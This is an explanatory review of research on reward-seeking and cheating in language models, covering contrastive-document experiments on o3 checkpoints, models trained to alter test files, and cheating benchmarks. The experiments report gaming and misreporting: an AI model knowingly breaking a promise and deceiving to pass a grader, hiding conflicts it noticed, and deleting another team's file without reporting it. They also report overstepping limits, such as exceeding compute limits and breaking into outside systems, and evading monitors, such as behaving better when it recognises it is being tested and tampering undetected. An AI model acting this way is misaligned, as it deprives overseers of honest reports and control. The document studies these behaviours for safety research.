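An earlier version failed because it described only one party's preference at a time. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must support European law and switched to comprehensions. Similarly, a model that learns what the grader rewards may infer that users like it too. Giving the two parties opposite preferences prevents this inference.

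The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models responded, because a model that read about other models' behavior might simply imitate it. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference. The study covered three coding style choices with no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional European regulations that a model had little reason to care about.

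Percentage points are a poor scale for averaging results from different tasks. A rise from 50% to 54% is minor, but a rise from 95% to 99% increases the odds from 19 to 1 to 99 to 1. Most of the averages therefore use the difference in log-odds:

Δ = logit R(G_f, D_¬f) − logit R(G_¬f, D_f), where logit(p) = log[p / (1 − p)]

A Δ of 0 means that the two copies behave alike, and each additional 0.69 doubles the ratio between their odds.

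### Checks on models with known aims

To test whether the method could identify a model's aim, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. They first instructed the model to serve one party in a workspace full of conflicting preferences, and kept the runs in which it did so. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning so that serving that party looked like its own goal, and trained it on the result.

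On short Python tasks, the method gave the right answer for all three versions. For example, in its use of comprehensions, the grader-pleasing version favoured the grader over users by 81 points. But on the other three sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the version rather than the method, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training had moved it towards users without fully reversing that preference.

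This explanation is reasonable, but it means that the direction of the gap in a single model doesn't reliably show what the model is aiming for. A change in the gap between two versions of the same model is better evidence, because if the documents about graders are more convincing than those about users, for instance, that should affect both versions.

### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment made such a comparison. OpenAI supplied four checkpoints, versions of a network saved during training, from a reinforcement-learning run that developed o3's abilities. The run included no safety training, so the results do not apply to the released o3. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions. They then tested these copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

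On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or European law. Gaps within pairs that excluded the grader changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have widened too, so that explanation is less likely. The researchers also examined other explanations, including the later checkpoints' longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the results.

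The growth was clearest on short Python tasks and on a task involving a promise. It was smaller, and for some pairs uncertain, on everyday programming exercises and on tasks that combined coding with a moral dilemma. The researchers don't know why. These tasks may give a model less reason to think about graders, or the model may not recall the documents while doing them.

Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty, because it matters more than quotation marks. In this task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a file-editing tool. The model must then break the promise or leave its coding task unfinished. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task no matter what, and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

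| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before it read the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they taught it to lie. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke the promise only 9% of the time, even though keeping it meant failing the task and going against the leadership. When the leadership wanted honesty but the grader did not reward it, the checkpoint usually broke the promise.

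The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after either set of documents than before. The researchers suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies more honest. The difference between the copies was much smaller than in the late checkpoint. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model had to falsify figures in a regulatory report or face bad consequences.

In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then worked out that an honest answer would fail the grader's tests, noted that its plan was deception, and carried it out. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often the model reasons this way.

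### Models that have learned to cheat

If the method measures a tendency to follow the grader, models that learned to cheat in training should score higher. Redwood Research provided two such models, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Both were trained on coding tasks where only passing the tests earned reward, and learned to alter the test files.

On short Python tasks, the average gap in comprehension use favouring the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's staff already had the impression that the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b sought reward more strongly than the Kimi K2.5 version. The Kimi result did not hold on the promise task, where the gaps were small or negative and very uncertain.

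The documents never mentioned altering test files. Learning only to alter test files would not explain why a model changes its quotation marks to suit a grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore think the models had acquired a broader tendency to satisfy graders. They suggest measuring the gap during training, since a sudden rise might be a sign that developers are rewarding something they did not intend.

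Learning to cheat can also lead models to behave in worse ways. In the 2024 experiment on models with access to their reward code, a few edited their own reward after training on milder forms of gaming. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic followed this up in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sabotage code, although the training had not rewarded these other behaviours. Ordinary safety training improved its behaviour in conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

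Inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions present cheating as acceptable, largely prevented the wider misbehaviour, although the model still learned to cheat. Højmark and colleagues call this remedy partial because models trained this way can still behave badly in other situations.

The spread of misbehaviour does not show that the model was seeking reward. The model received no reward for sabotage in training, and a model that had come to see itself as a rule-breaker might behave the same way. The contrastive test is more specific because it changes only the model's beliefs about who prefers what.

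### Following the grader and planning for reward

Even a large gap does not show that a model selects actions by predicted reward, as AIXI does. A model that forecast its score for every possible program would switch to the grader's preferred quotation marks. So would a model that had learned a rule to write whatever graders like, even if it never forecast a score or compared alternatives. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to cover both, along with models that want approval for its own sake and models that want it to avoid being modified.

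Telling these apart would require different experiments. The documents could describe graders that reward one feature more than another, to test whether the model makes the trade that yields the higher total. They could also describe an unfamiliar route to reward that takes several steps. The transcript about the promise contains something like a forecast, since the model reasons that an honest answer would fail the tests. But it predicts only whether one course of action would pass or fail, which is far from maximising total reward over many steps, and none of the evidence on language models shows any of them doing that.

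The method has other limits. A model that shows no gap may be indifferent to the grader, or it may not have recalled the documents. The researchers had to revise their documents and training methods many times before they got reliable results. Training on the documents also creates a new model, which might differ from the original in unintended ways. More capable models might notice that their beliefs had been altered and hide how they would otherwise behave. The rise during training comes from a single run, tested mostly on short programming tasks.

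### How often current models cheat

Cheating is easier to measure, and some of the latest results are encouraging. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report the deletion.

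The table combines rates from Gray Swan, Faisal's article and a Ukrainian report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
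| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The best models cheated in about one run in a hundred, so current training methods don't make frequent cheating unavoidable. The table compares models at a single point in time, so it doesn't show a trend. There is some evidence of improvement at OpenAI. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol, another of its models.

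Other evidence from 2026 is less encouraging. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Most of them would not admit it when asked. The institute counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the scope of the task. It used another language model to look for such actions, and it treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because this monitor can miss cases. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) concluded in September that models were increasingly cheating on tests. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July while looking for ways to raise their scores on a cybersecurity test.

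A model's cheating rate also depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a rate of about 30% on a benchmark that peralice helped to develop. Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% on that benchmark, and nearly all of its cheating occurred in two environments.

In one environment where Fable 5.2 did cheat, peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. Low cheating rates on safety tests may therefore be partly due to newer models recognising that they are being tested. peralice calls these findings, which come from a couple of days' work, very tentative. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI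 also warns that awareness of being evaluated limits what can be concluded from its results.

The fall from 34% to 7% resembles the effect of the documents about honest graders, since in both cases the model behaved better when it believed somebody was judging its conduct. But the model may also have inferred something from the line in the prompt about what the user wanted. The contrastive method was designed to remove this ambiguity.

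### A sentence that stopped the cheating

Some cheating may come from confusion about what the user wants. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) gave models 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests. One of the five tests contradicted the specification, so a program that followed the specification could not pass them all. For example, the palindrome task required the program to ignore case and punctuation, but one test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also told them that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

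In 600 runs with five models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. These three models recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of cases but clearly disclosed it in only 27%. When the researchers had described workplace dilemmas and asked GPT-5.6 what it would do, it had never chosen a shortcut, so a model's stated intentions were a poor guide to its behaviour. A warning that a human auditor would review every change had no reliable effect.

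Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification took priority if a test contradicted it. With this sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 runs, including two that had cheated in 69% and 100% of runs without it. Each model had only 40 runs, so the result is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 7% for any one of them.

The result counts against the idea that these models would do anything to pass. The instructions still made acceptance depend on passing every test, and all seven models gave up acceptance. Many of the earlier cheats may have been attempts to satisfy contradictory instructions, although this does not excuse the models for failing to mention the conflict. The sentence could also have changed what the models expected the grader to reward, in which case a reward-seeking model would have stopped cheating too.

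Instructions worked less well on harder tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, with and without instructions not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more after being told not to. Some models that had searched the web for answers began to probe the system running the test instead.

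Ozer and Nti's added sentence resolved a contradiction, so the model could then do the task by writing an ordinary program. By contrast, Kouremetis's added instructions ruled out a shortcut but left the challenge as hard as before. Without instructions against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1% honestly.

Agents also cheat more often after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and let them see their teammates' work. When agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough for acceptance, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's submission, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to copy, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had seen an accepted cheat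 and 32% among those that had seen none.

Most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected", so acceptance was not the only influence. If they had cheated only because they expected the grader to reward it, the label should have deterred most of them. Some may have expected a second attempt to succeed, but the result also fits simple imitation. A high rate of cheating is therefore weak evidence of reward-seeking unless an experiment separates the effect of what agents have seen from the effect of the reward they expect.

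### When breaking the rules pays

Clearer instructions do not remove the incentive to cheat if training rewards cheating. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks that an agent could complete within the rules, though breaking a rule earned more reward. One task limited how often the agent could use an outside computing service, but exceeding the limit produced more useful work and therefore more reward. In another, the agent had to repair software and publish evidence that the repair worked, but its reward depended only on the reported results.

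Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, with a policy-gradient method. On the repair task, training on reward alone brought the reported score close to its maximum while the real repairs got worse. On the computing task, the agent did more real work, but increasingly by exceeding its limit. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded rule-breaking, the agent gained reward by breaking the limit in 97.9% of test runs after 128 updates. The reward in the computing task measured useful work accurately but left out the limit, so measuring the work more accurately would not have helped.

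A penalty of λ makes obeying a rule the better choice only if λ exceeds the extra reward from breaking it, as in Africa and Ting's proof. If the best honest run earns 0.6 and the best dishonest run earns 0.9, any penalty above 0.3 is enough. Shen tested a penalty of 1. On 32 new tasks with changing rules about evidence, an agent trained with the penalty finished without a violation in 89.1% of runs, compared with 53.1% for an agent trained on reward alone. Both agents completed all the real work. Introducing the penalty after an agent had learned to break the rules only partly removed the habit.

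This calculation assumes that the penalty always applies. Shen's environments record every violation, but a real developer would have to detect them. If a monitor catches a violation with probability q, the average penalty is qλ, so in the example a penalty of 1 works only if q is above 30%. At 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 3. These figures also assume that q stays the same during training. In REALab, the simulated world of movable blocks, the agent learned to tamper in ways that its detector missed.
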